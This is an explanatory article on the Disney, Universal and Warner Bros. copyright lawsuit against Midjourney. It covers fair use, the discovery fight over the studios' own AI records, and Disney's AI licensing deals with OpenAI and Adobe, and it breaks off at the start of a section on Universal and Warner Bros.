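# Midjourney's demand for Hollywood studios' internal AI records in the Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. copyright lawsuit

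## The lawsuit and the rules for exchanging evidence

*Disney Enterprises v. Midjourney* (No. 2:25-cv-05275) is a copyright lawsuit in the federal trial court in Los Angeles. The plaintiffs are companies belonging to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. (the studios). The defendant, Midjourney, runs a subscription service that turns written descriptions into images and short videos. The studios allege that Midjourney copied their films and characters to build the service, and that it now delivers pictures of Darth Vader, Bugs Bunny and other characters to paying subscribers. Midjourney's main defence is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. To support that defence, Midjourney wants the studios to hand over records of how they develop and use AI. In a court filing quoted in *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), Midjourney argued that if the studios also train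 AI on other people's copyrighted works, this would be "powerful evidence" that their industry regards such copying as fair use.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. filed its own suit on 4 September, and the court now handles the two as one case. The dispute over the studios' AI records concerns what evidence Midjourney may collect, and its outcome will not by itself decide whether Midjourney infringed the studios' copyrights. On 15 June 2026, the judge in charge of evidence disputes ordered the studios to produce some of the records and refused Midjourney's broader requests, as Law360 reported in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

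### How an image generator works

Midjourney's software is a diffusion model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) identifies the same type of system behind the rival tools Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Building one starts with training images, each paired with a written description. According to Shirvani's *Image Generation Models* (2026), the many image-text pairs on the internet help these systems produce what users ask for. Midjourney said its models needed billions of images in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing in which Disney, Universal and Midjourney set out their positions and their plans for gathering evidence.

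Training changes a neural network, a very large mathematical function that converts input numbers into output numbers. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern network has billions of them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the training process. The weights start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. Developers run training examples through the network, measure the error on each, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this until the outputs become useful.

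*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a diffusion model learns to remove noise. Software gradually adds random noise to a training image until nothing of the picture remains. This part is fixed and involves no learning. Developers then train the network to remove the noise one step at a time. If they also feed in the caption at every step, training adjusts the weights to link words with visual features, so that "lightsaber" makes a glowing blade more likely in the result.

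A user of the finished system types a request, called a prompt. The software generates random noise and repeatedly applies the trained cleaning step, using the prompt to guide each pass, until it produces a new image, called the output. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same prompt usually yields a different picture.

The finished model is therefore a file of weights, not a folder of pictures. Midjourney relies on this in arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and contain no copies of the works, according to the law firm Shumaker in *AI Copyright Showdown*. But training such a model requires first copying the images onto a computer, and the trained weights can produce pictures very close to a film still. Georgetown Law described examples from Disney and Universal's 2025 complaint. The prompt "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" returned a realistic Yoda, and "animated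 toys", which names no film or character, returned scenes from *Toy Story*.

### Copying in training and copying in outputs

The studios claim that Midjourney infringed when it copied their works to build and refine its models. They separately claim that it infringes again whenever the service generates, displays or distributes an image or video of one of their characters. As a fallback, they argue that Midjourney is liable for its subscribers' infringement if the law treats subscribers as the ones who copy.

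Midjourney calls training on publicly available images "a textbook fair use". It responds to the claim about outputs by arguing that its users, not the company, make the images. It also argues that most of the more than one billion images users had made by October 2025 are unrelated to the studios' works, and that many of the related ones are commentary or non-commercial fan art.

Shumaker points out that even if training is fair use, a highly recognisable output may still infringe. If the studios' AI records contained proof that a studio had trained its own model on unlicensed images, that could help Midjourney defend against the training claim, but it would do much less to excuse delivering a picture of Yoda to a subscriber.

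### The four fair-use factors

Fair use is a defence, so it falls to Midjourney to establish it, and that is one reason the company is looking for evidence in the studios' files. Section 107 of the copyright statute, the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, lists four factors that a court must consider:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Midjourney calls its training highly "transformative", meaning that it used the images for a new purpose (relating words to visual things); the studios stress that it sells subscriptions to the result.
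- The nature of the copyrighted work. Films and cartoon characters are creative works, which copyright protects more strongly than factual ones, so this factor tends to favour the studios.
- The amount and substantiality of what the defendant copied. Training normally takes in whole images, but a court may also consider whether the purpose required that much, and how much of the original reaches the public through outputs.
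- The effect of the use on the potential market for, or value of, the work. For an image generator, this can mean customers who accept a Midjourney picture in place of an official one, or fees that AI companies would otherwise have paid for permission.

The studios' own conduct is most relevant to the fourth statutory factor, usually called market harm. The U.S. Copyright Office divides this factor into lost sales, dilution of the market by AI-made works, lost licensing opportunities and public benefits. Lost licensing depends on whether there is a market in which owners are, or plausibly could be, paid for letting others use their works in AI. Midjourney denies that such a market exists for the data needed to train leading image models. Contracts in which a studio sold or bought training rights would weaken that position, while records of a studio training on unlicensed material would give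 it some support.

Courts have no formula for combining the factors. The House of Representatives report accompanying the statute calls fair use "an equitable rule of reason" and leaves each case to be decided on its own facts. Because the test is so open, a defendant can argue that a wide range of evidence is relevant, as Midjourney has.

### Industry custom and unclean hands

The studios' behaviour also relates to Midjourney's defence through industry custom, which is what businesses in a field ordinarily do. A party may offer custom as evidence that its own conduct was reasonable. *Wall Data*, a 2006 decision of the federal appeals court that covers California, connects custom to fair use. As Tushnet (2026) recounts in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, the judges wrote that fair use is appropriate where a reasonable copyright owner would have consented, and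 they treated custom as a guide to what such an owner would accept. Evidence about the studios would be stronger here than evidence about other AI companies, since the studios are themselves copyright owners. It would still be limited, because a studio that trains a model on other people's pictures has not, by doing so, agreed to let others train on its own.

Unclean hands is a separate defence that can bar a plaintiff from relief because of the plaintiff's own misconduct, but courts rarely accept it. According to Tushnet, the misconduct must be serious and directly related to the subject of the lawsuit, and the defendant must show that it personally suffered from it. The last requirement is a problem for Midjourney because, if a studio copied a stranger's photographs to train a model, the obvious victim is the photographer.

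Shumaker cautions against treating the records dispute as an unclean-hands argument and suggests that Midjourney is mainly probing the studios' claims of harm and the scope of the court order they want. Those may be the more promising uses of the evidence, but Midjourney listed unclean hands among the legal issues in October 2025, and Mealey's, a legal news service, reported in *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026) that the company invoked it again alongside fair use.

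### Discovery: relevance and proportionality

During discovery, the stage before a US civil trial when the sides exchange evidence, each side must give the other the relevant documents it requests and answer its written questions. Each side can also question witnesses under oath in sessions called depositions. Midjourney sent its first requests on 1 October 2025, and Disney and Universal sent theirs a week later. The sides agreed that Midjourney could take 20 depositions of the studios' people, the studios could take 10 of Midjourney's, and each side could take five more of outsiders.

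At the start of discovery, Midjourney said in a joint report with Disney and Universal that it would seek evidence about the studios' use of Midjourney and similar tools, including by individual employees and contractors. It also planned to seek evidence about the studios' "actual or contemplated" development of such tools, their use of web crawlers to collect material they do not own, and how they created the images in the complaint. If one side withholds requested material, the other can file a motion to compel, which asks the court to order its production.

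Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1) sets the limits. A party may obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, as long as no privilege protects it. Relevance is a fairly low bar: a document meets it if it could help to prove or disprove something that matters to a claim or defence. Proportionality concerns whether the material is worth the trouble. The judge considers:

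- the importance of the issues and the amount of money at stake;
- each side's resources and its access to the information;
- how much the material would help to resolve the issues;
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

Rule-makers gave this test its present prominence in amendments that took effect on 1 December 2015. According to the Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015), they received more than 2,000 public comments beforehand, including complaints that several of the factors were ambiguous. Judges retain considerable discretion in applying the factors.

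Suppose a photographer sues a calendar publisher for $15,000 for printing one picture without permission. The publisher suspects that the photographer often lets people use pictures for free, which would be relevant to market harm, and requests every email the photographer has sent in twelve years. Some of those emails are almost certainly relevant, but recovering the old accounts would cost $40,000 and a lawyer would need weeks to read them. The photographer also keeps a two-page ledger of every paid and free use. A judge would probably order the photographer to produce the ledger but not the emails, even the relevant ones. Lawyers call the smaller production documents "sufficient to show" a fact, as opposed to "all documents" about it. Much of the argument over the studios' records is about that difference.

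Midjourney has benefited from such limits itself. In an earlier lawsuit, visual artists wanted every dataset that Midjourney had used to train its models. Midjourney resisted producing any except those it had obtained from LAION, a non-profit that publishes large collections of links to captioned web images, arguing that the rest were irrelevant and too burdensome to produce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Midjourney in its June 2025 *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets*. In the studios' lawsuit, Midjourney is the party asking for more. The parties' difference in size complicates the weighing, because Midjourney has a few dozen employees and each studio group has thousands. The studios can better afford a search but also have far more to search through.

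A different rule protects work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because of a lawsuit they are bringing or expect. An opponent can sometimes obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it. Papers that would reveal a lawyer's thinking are much harder to obtain. The June 2026 ruling, as quoted by Tushnet, treated them as "virtually undiscoverable". The rule matters here because the studios' side typed prompts into Midjourney while preparing to sue.

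### The two judges

Two judges share the case, and the full docket number ends in their initials, JAK-AJR. District Judge John A. Kronstadt presides, rules on motions that could end a claim, and would conduct any trial. Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin decides discovery disputes. District judges, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, hold office for life. They appoint their court's magistrate judges to renewable eight-year terms. A magistrate judge may run an entire civil case if every party consents, but Disney, Universal and Midjourney declined that option in October 2025.

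In September 2026, the two judges were handling different parts of the case. PayAuthors reported in *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) that Judge Richlin had approved the procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training images and captions. Midjourney's motion to defeat the studios' contributory infringement claim was meanwhile awaiting a decision from Judge Kronstadt.

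A party that loses a discovery dispute before the magistrate judge has 14 days to ask the district judge to review the ruling, and must show a clear error or a mistake of law. Midjourney filed its request on 29 June 2026, 14 days after Judge Richlin's ruling. The Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* reports that Judge Kronstadt later heard argument on the request and questioned the limits on Midjourney's access to the studios' AI records.

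## 2025: the studios' complaints and Midjourney's answer

The lawsuit began on 11 June 2025 with Disney and Universal's 110-page *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, called it the first case that major Hollywood studios had brought against a generative AI company. Most of the complaint is about the pictures Midjourney produces, but Disney and Universal also made claims about their licensing business and their own technology that are relevant to Midjourney's later request for their AI records.

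### The characters and the comparisons

Lawyers call the films, shows and characters in a copyright suit the asserted works. Disney's include Darth Vader, Yoda, Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Simpsons, Buzz Lightyear and Elsa from *Frozen*. Universal's include the Minions, Shrek, the Boss Baby and Po from *Kung Fu Panda*.

The complaint contains 31 side-by-side comparisons, each showing a prompt, the picture Midjourney returned, and a studio image of the same character. Most of the prompts name the character, and several describe something like a film frame, such as "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". A few are much vaguer. "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* Disney and Universal also reprinted tests by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who got Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from the single word "screencap".

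The vaguer prompts are important because Midjourney says its users make the images. Someone who types "screencap" has not asked for Elsa, so it is harder to argue that the user chose to copy her. Disney and Universal say that Midjourney reproduces their characters "consistently", but they don't say how many prompts they tried. Their comparisons show that the service can produce these pictures, but not how often it does. The missing prompts became a separate discovery dispute in 2026.

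Disney and Universal also searched Midjourney's Explore page, a public gallery of images made for subscribers. Searches for "Shrek", "Yoda" and many other names returned screens full of those characters, often with the prompts that had produced them. The studios argue that Midjourney therefore knows what its service makes and advertises it.

The studios had less evidence about training, because they had not seen Midjourney's data. They argued that a model that draws their characters so faithfully must have learned from copies of them. They also cited interviews in which David Holz, Midjourney's founder and chief executive, described collecting "all the text it can, all the images it can" and, by their account, confirmed that the company had not asked copyright owners for consent. This is good evidence that the characters appeared in the training images, but weaker evidence of which works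 Midjourney copied, because the model could also have learned the characters from posters, photographs of toys and fan art on the web.

Disney and Universal said Midjourney harmed them by using their characters without paying, which undercuts "existing and potential licensing markets" in which other companies pay for permission. That gives Midjourney a reason to ask what licences the studios have sold or considered, including for AI. The two studios also cited "advanced machine learning for de-aging actors in movies" as an example of their own innovation. This confirmed that they had AI projects Midjourney could ask about, though making an actor look younger need not involve training on other people's pictures.

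### Direct and secondary infringement

Lawyers call the main claim, that Midjourney itself does the copying, direct infringement. The fallback claim, about copying by subscribers, is secondary infringement, which Disney and Universal plead in two forms:

- Vicarious infringement requires that Midjourney could control the subscribers' infringement and profited directly from it. Disney and Universal point to its power to block prompts and close accounts, and to subscriptions costing $10 to $120 a month.
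- Contributory infringement requires that Midjourney knew of the infringement and encouraged it or materially helped. Disney and Universal rely on the Explore page and on letters they sent before suing.

To show profit, Disney and Universal cite reported revenue of $300 million in 2024. They also refer to nearly 21 million subscribers, but that cannot be the number of paying customers, because 21 million people would pay about $2.5 billion a year even on the cheapest plan. Elsewhere in the complaint, the studios call them "users", which is more plausible.

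### The warning letters and the missing safeguards

Disney and Universal each sent Midjourney a cease-and-desist letter naming characters that its service was reproducing. On 11 December 2024, Midjourney told Disney's lawyers that it was reviewing their letter. Disney and Universal say it sent Disney nothing further and never answered Universal. Midjourney released V7, a new version of its image model, on 3 April 2025. The letters support the claim that any infringement was wilful, which would raise the possible damages.

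Disney and Universal say they also asked Midjourney to adopt safeguards that other AI services already use, such as rejecting prompts for protected characters and checking each image before showing it to the subscriber. Midjourney already blocked prompts for nudity and violence, so Disney and Universal argue that it could have blocked Darth Vader too and chose not to. The comparison is imperfect because some pictures of Darth Vader are lawful parodies or commentary, and software would have trouble identifying them. But that difficulty does not explain why Midjourney had no filter for the most obvious requests.

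Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 4 September, contains stronger evidence on this point. Midjourney had launched a video service on 18 June, a week after Disney and Universal sued. The service lets subscribers "animate" an image into a clip of about five seconds. According to the complaint, it at first refused to animate many images of Warner Bros. characters. Midjourney then removed those blocks. On 13 August it announced an improvement to its "video moderation" that would result in "fewer blocked jobs". A job is one request and the images or video it returns.

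If this account is right, Midjourney had a working way to recognise at least some of the characters and turned it off during a lawsuit about them. Warner Bros. treats the blocks as proof that Midjourney knew the images were infringing. The blocks don't prove this, because a company may block doubtful material out of caution without believing it is illegal.

The rest of the Warner Bros. complaint resembles the earlier one, and the same law firm, Jenner & Block, filed both. The characters include Superman, Batman, Wonder Woman, Bugs Bunny, Tom and Jerry, Scooby-Doo, the Powerpuff Girls, and Rick and Morty. The prompt "classic comic book superhero battle", which names no character, returned Superman, Batman and the Flash. Warner Bros. also objected to Midjourney TV, which began streaming videos made with the service around the clock in late July 2025. A free channel showing the studios' characters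 would compete with television more directly than a single picture does, so it could strengthen the case for market harm.

### The damages and the injunction

Disney and Universal asked for Midjourney's profits and compensation for their own losses or, if they choose, statutory damages, which do not require proof of a particular loss. The copyright statute normally allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The two studios asked for the maximum, along with their legal costs and a jury trial. Warner Bros. sought unspecified damages, Midjourney's profits and an end to the infringement, according to *Warner Bros. sues Midjourney for AI images of Superman, Batman*.

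Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, so a million images of Shrek drawn from one film would bring a single award. For every hundred works, the total would range from $75,000 to $15 million, or up to 5% of Midjourney's reported revenue for 2024. An award of profits could be much larger if the studios could show how much of the company's income came from their characters.

The greatest threat to Midjourney may be the injunction that Disney and Universal are seeking. It would forbid further copying of their works and bar Midjourney from offering its image or video service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". Georgetown Law expected such an order to force at least a temporary shutdown of the whole service. Under that wording, Midjourney could reopen with adequate filters. But Disney and Universal also argue that the trained model contains copies of their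 works, and if the court agreed, filters might not be enough.

### Midjourney's answer

Midjourney filed its 43-page answer to Disney and Universal on 6 August 2025, a month before Warner Bros. sued. Midjourney (2025) pleaded fair use, citing recent federal rulings, and compared training to how people learn to draw, by picking up patterns and techniques through practice and "not by memorizing individual artworks". The comparison does little to defend the outputs, since a human artist who sold faithful drawings of Elsa could also infringe copyright.

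In its answer, Midjourney also stressed the role of users, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Midjourney files Answer to Disney suit* (2025) reported. That matters because direct infringement normally requires that the defendant itself did the copying. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the intellectual property lawyer Randall McCarthy said that a generated image may be only a draft that the user then changes. If courts must judge each output separately, by its context and final use, the studios' case becomes slower and more expensive.

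Midjourney also argued that Disney and Universal should have used its takedown procedure. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects some online services from damages for their users' infringements if, among other conditions, they remove material when the copyright owner reports it. The studios' letters named characters, whereas a takedown notice would have identified particular images by web address and given the users who made them a chance to respond.

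This argument has two difficulties. Removing one picture of Shrek does not stop the next prompt from producing another, so the studios would have to keep sending notices. Congress also designed this part of the law mainly for material that users upload, whereas Midjourney's own software generates the pictures.

### "Have it both ways"

The part of the answer that led to the dispute over AI records was an accusation of hypocrisy. Midjourney said that Disney and Universal "cannot have it both ways": they could not profit from "industry-standard AI training practices" by using Midjourney and other generative tools while suing Midjourney over the same practices. Videomaker's *Midjourney responds to Disney and Universal's AI copyright lawsuit* quotes the passage. Midjourney supported it with two factual allegations:

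- "Many dozens" of Midjourney's subscribers had email addresses linked to Disney and Universal, which suggested that the studios' employees used the service. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying 'Have It Both Ways' with AI* (2025) reported this claim.
- Visual-effects companies and other vendors that work with Disney and Universal widely used Midjourney, according to the account of the answer in Dataconomy's *Midjourney says Disney lawsuit ignores fair use rights* (2025).

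These are allegations, and a defendant does not have to attach evidence to an answer. Midjourney also cited a public statement by Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive. PetaPixel reported that Iger called the technology "an invaluable tool for artists" at Disney's annual meeting in March 2025.

Even if the allegation about email addresses is true, it proves little by itself. Disney and Universal have thousands of employees, and a work address does not show whether a manager approved the subscription or whether any of the images reached a film. Some of the accounts could belong to staff checking for infringement. A Disney artist who used Midjourney to sketch a Disney character would not be copying anyone else's work. The vendors' use could matter more if their work went into finished films with a studio's knowledge, but only contracts, emails and testimony would show that.

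In October 2025, Midjourney made broader claims in the joint report it filed with Disney and Universal. It said that many of the studios' employees and creative partners had used its service professionally and for the studios' benefit. It also said that set designs in an Oscar-winning film, which it did not name, were based on users' images, and that it had "reason to believe" the studios had developed or used other generative models trained on publicly available images or text.

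The claim about other models is the most relevant to whether training is fair use, but it is also the one Midjourney was least able to prove on its own. Midjourney can search its own records for studio email addresses and see what those subscribers made, but it has no such records for a model that a studio built privately or bought from another company.

### How the defences led to the request for records

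JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations* lists the defences in Midjourney's answer. Because discovery covers material relevant to any claim or defence, several of them gave Midjourney grounds to ask about the studios' conduct:

- **Fair use** opened the way to questions about industry custom and market harm, including how the studios train their own models and what training rights they have bought or sold.
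- **Unclean hands** rested on the studios' use of Midjourney and of other generative AI tools, so Midjourney could ask about both.
- **Acquiescence, estoppel and waiver** all depend on whether the studios accepted Midjourney's conduct, led it to believe that they would not object, or gave up their rights. Midjourney could ask which managers knew that employees used the service, and when they knew.
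- **Licence** depends on whether the studios gave permission. Midjourney could ask for contracts, and perhaps for evidence of the terms that employees accepted when they subscribed.

If Midjourney had argued only that its users make the images, it would have had much less reason to ask how a studio trains a model. Midjourney does not have to win on a defence to obtain evidence about it, although a judge may be reluctant to order an expensive search for evidence about a weak one. By June 2026, Tushnet recounts, Midjourney was asking the court to compel the studios to produce documents about their development and use of AI.

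In the joint report, Midjourney said it expected testimony from visual-effects companies, other licensees and the studios' former employees. Disney and Universal said they knew of no significant witnesses outside the two sides except Midjourney's subscribers. All three companies agreed to seek a protective order with several levels of confidentiality for sensitive business information. Such an order would make it harder for a studio to withhold AI records merely because they are secret.

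### Consolidation and the schedule

On 5 September 2025, the day after Warner Bros. sued, Disney and Universal told the court that the two lawsuits were related. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and Midjourney (2025) later jointly asked Judge Kronstadt to combine the cases to avoid duplicate evidence and inconsistent rulings. The judge agreed on 4 November, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* (2025). The order, reprinted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers' suit v. Midjourney* (2025), combines the cases for all purposes, including trial, with Disney's as the lead case.

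Midjourney agreed to consolidation but worried about its effect on discovery. The three studio groups would all want largely the same documents from Midjourney, while Midjourney would have to investigate a third large company. It estimated that adding Warner Bros. would increase its own discovery work by at least 50%. For that reason it wanted more time, and Disney, Universal and Midjourney submitted competing schedules in October 2025:

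| Stage | Disney and Universal's proposal | Midjourney's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| End of discovery, except from experts | 17 August 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| First expert disclosures | 14 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
| End of expert discovery | 23 November 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Last day to file motions | 21 December 2026 | 29 March 2027 |

During negotiations, Disney and Universal offered to end ordinary discovery on 14 September 2026 and Midjourney offered 9 October, a gap of 25 days. When the talks failed, each side went back to its original proposal, leaving them 12 weeks apart. The parties estimated that the trial would last 14 court days.

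They also disagreed about the deadline for adding works to the case. Disney and Universal wanted to be able to add them until three months before discovery closed, because they expected to find more infringed works in Midjourney's databases. Midjourney wanted the deadline to be 26 January 2026 so that it would have time to investigate who owned each work and prepare its defences. Each added work would increase the possible statutory damages.

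The two sides also disagreed over the number of interrogatories, which are written questions that the other side must answer under oath. The federal rules allow each party 25 for each opponent, which would have given the 12 plaintiff companies 300 in total. Disney and Universal offered to limit each of the three studio groups to 25 and to let Midjourney put 25 to each group. Midjourney wanted the studios to share 25 common questions, with five extra for each group.

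Judge Kronstadt set 19 August 2026 as the deadline for private mediation, in which a neutral person tries to help the sides settle. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025) gave that date but no date for the end of discovery or for trial. The case continued after the mediation deadline passed.

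## 2025 and 2026: what is public about the studios' own use of AI

Midjourney accused the studios of profiting from the same practices they were suing over. Public information is enough to check part of that accusation without discovery, mostly for Disney. Gizmodo's *Midjourney Thinks Hollywood Should Fess Up About Using AI* called Disney the most transparent of the three about its interest in generative AI. Disney has announced a licence for its characters, AI tools for its staff and advertisers, and image models customised with its own artwork. It did not describe training a model on other people's works without permission in any of these announcements, and that conduct would help Midjourney most.

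### Licensing, using and training

A studio that licenses its characters to an AI company is acting as a seller. The deal is evidence of a licensing market, which favours the studios on the question of market harm.

A studio's AI training would support Midjourney's argument from industry custom if the studio used other people's pictures without permission, but not if it used only its own films, because then it would not be copying anyone else's work.

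Using a tool bought from another company proves neither point by itself. The artist using the tool did not train it, and the studio may know little about where the supplier got its data. Such use would be stronger evidence if the managers who bought the tool knew that its maker had trained it on unlicensed works and thought this was acceptable.

### The agreement between Disney and OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, six months after Disney sued Midjourney, Disney and OpenAI announced that Disney would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI (Disney and OpenAI, 2025). For three years, people would be able to make short videos of the characters with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and still images with its chatbot, ChatGPT. The licence included costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but not actors' voices or likenesses. This exclusion probably explains why the licence covered only "animated,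 masked and creature characters", with people such as Luke Skywalker appearing in drawn versions.

The licensed characters included Darth Vader, Yoda and Iron Man, all of whom appear in Disney's complaint against Midjourney. The agreement is unusually direct evidence about the market because it involves the same owner, characters and basic service.

The payment terms are harder to interpret. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI for shares and also receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. Lichtenberg's *‘Creativity is the new productivity’* (2025) quoted Bob Iger as saying that the deal had "a license fee associated with it". In Disney's *Q1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Iger told investors that the licence covered 30-second videos of about 250 characters and that Disney was "getting paid". But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for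 Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in warrants, with no cash licensing fee. Both accounts can be true, because warrants have value, but it would still be difficult to work out from them what an AI company would pay for the right to generate images of a character such as Yoda.

Disney also kept some control over how its characters appeared. Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025) reports that a joint committee would check users' videos against a long list of situations in which Disney did not want its characters shown. No such list restricts subscribers to an unlicensed service, so the studios could argue that Midjourney harms the characters' value as well as costing the studios a licensing fee.

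OpenAI's rights were exclusive for the first year, after which Disney could make similar deals with other AI companies, according to TechCrunch's *Disney’s OpenAI deal is exclusive for just one year* (2025). Exclusivity is worth less when a competitor offers the same characters without a licence, which supports the studios' claim of harm. Midjourney could reply that Disney could not have sold it the same licence during that year.

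### The terms on training

In their announcement, Disney and OpenAI promised to respect "the rights of content owners in relation to the outputs of models" but did not mention training. Piracy Monitor's *Disney invests $1B in OpenAI, licenses 200 copyrighted characters* quotes Variety as reporting that the agreement did not allow OpenAI to use Disney's intellectual property in its models, but the quotation is missing a word, probably "training". The law firm Bird Marella (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the full terms.

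If Variety's account is right and the missing word is "training", the licence covered only outputs. The studios could then make little use of it against Midjourney's claim that no market exists for the data needed to train leading image models. It would help them much more in arguing that Midjourney's pictures replace something they could sell.

An outputs-only licence also leaves unclear how Sora was supposed to draw the characters. Piracy Monitor suggested that the software might look up reference material when a user asked for a character, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Another possibility is that OpenAI's models had already learned to draw them. Lichtenberg noted that people had been making unapproved Disney princesses with OpenAI's tools before the deal. The law professor Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that agreements like this one make illegal outputs legal, whether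 or not the training was fair use.

This lets Midjourney argue that Disney may not regard unlicensed training as intolerable, since it was prepared to invest in, license to and buy from a company that may have trained on its films without asking. But an owner who makes a deal with someone who has already used its property has not necessarily agreed to that use. That same week, Disney also sent Google a letter accusing it of training AI models on Disney's works without compensation. Iger said earlier talks with Google had failed, whereas OpenAI had agreed to pay a fee and adopt safeguards.

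Sag also thought companies could build image and video models entirely from licensed material, with the right partners. By contrast, he said licensing enough text for language models "would take a billion" deals. His view weakens Midjourney's position on the market for training images, although it concerns what companies could do, not how many actually pay.

### The end of the agreement

On 2 February 2026, Iger was still telling investors that Disney would show selected Sora videos on its streaming service, Disney+. On 24 March, OpenAI said it would close Sora, which ended the plan after 103 days. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products. Downloads of the app had fallen by 45% by January.

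OpenAI said it and Disney were winding down their partnership. A person familiar with the deal told Axios that no money had changed hands, which suggests that Disney never made the $1 billion investment. The transaction, as originally announced, was conditional on final contracts and board approval.

According to AP (2026), Disney said it respected "OpenAI's decision to exit the video generation business" and would continue to work with AI platforms that respect creators' rights. OpenAI shut the Sora website and app on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which lets other companies' software use Sora.

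Midjourney can now point out that Disney's most prominent AI licence apparently earned it no money. The studios can reasonably answer that the deal ended because OpenAI left the video business, not because it thought the characters were worthless. Potential markets count too, so an agreement that two large companies were willing to announce still has some value as evidence, even though it collapsed.

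This is only one deal, and Bird Marella described Disney as the first major studio to license its most valuable content for tools of this kind, which implies that neither Universal nor Warner Bros. had made a comparable agreement by December 2025. Sag called the deal partly a hedge against Hollywood's lawsuits. If he is right, OpenAI offered some of what it did to avoid being sued, and Disney might have received less for its characters in an ordinary licensing deal.

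### AI tools at Disney

Disney was also a customer under the OpenAI agreement. It planned to give ChatGPT to its employees and build new products with OpenAI's models. This may help Midjourney more than the character licence does. If Sag is right that nobody could license enough text to train a language model, then ChatGPT must depend heavily on unlicensed text, and Disney was ready to pay for a product built on it. A court could accept this and still find that it shows little about images, or about what Disney does when it trains a model itself.

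Disney also uses AI in advertising. Early in 2026, Disney (2026) told investors that it expected a new AI planning tool and a video generator to improve its work with advertisers. Whether the generator belongs with ordinary software purchases or with training depends on who built it and what they built it from.

Public statements about film and television production are more general. Josh D'Amaro, who succeeded Iger as chief executive, said in August 2026 that AI lets Disney work "faster and smarter", particularly in pre-production (planning before filming, including design and storyboards) and post-production (including editing and visual effects), according to Disney's (2026) account of the earnings call. This confirms that Disney uses AI in production, but the same description could apply to software that sorts footage or removes a wire from a shot.

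D'Amaro added that the creative process would "always be human-centered, artist-driven, and creator-led". This published AI policy is very broad and covers who directs the work, but not what a model may be trained on, so it neither confirms nor rules out what Midjourney suspects.

Disney's businesses have also had their own AI systems and processes. *Josh D'Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Karandeep Anand, who became chief technology officer in September 2026, had orders to standardise them and was meeting resistance. Anand came from Character.AI, which Disney had ordered a year earlier to stop using its characters. If each business has chosen its own tools, a general statement from the chief executive cannot describe them all. That strengthens Midjourney's case for seeing internal records, but Disney would also have to search more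 places to find them.

### Custom models from Adobe

The clearest public example of model training at one of the studios is Disney's work with Adobe. On 9 November 2026, Adobe (2026) announced a multi-year alliance built partly on Firefly Foundry, a service for making custom versions of its Firefly image models. Staff at Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs the theme parks, were already experimenting with a model that turns rough hand-drawn sketches into finished concept art. The companies also planned custom models for post-production and visual effects at the film studios. The models would be tailored to Disney's properties, according to *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026).

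Customising a model normally means training a general image model further on a smaller collection. Here that collection is Disney's own characters, settings and visual styles, which Disney is entitled to copy. Other people's pictures would have been used earlier, when Adobe trained the general model. According to gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026), Adobe used licensed and public-domain content for Firefly.

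If that is accurate, the Adobe models help the studios' case. They are evidence that a film company can get useful image software without unlicensed copying, and that at least one AI developer obtains permission for training images. But that account of Firefly comes from a news aggregator, and it matches Adobe's marketing to companies worried about copyright. The alliance also dates from November 2026, so it is weak evidence of what was customary when Midjourney trained its models. Midjourney would want to know which general models Disney's teams used before Adobe's, and whether they still use them.

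### Universal and Warner Bros.

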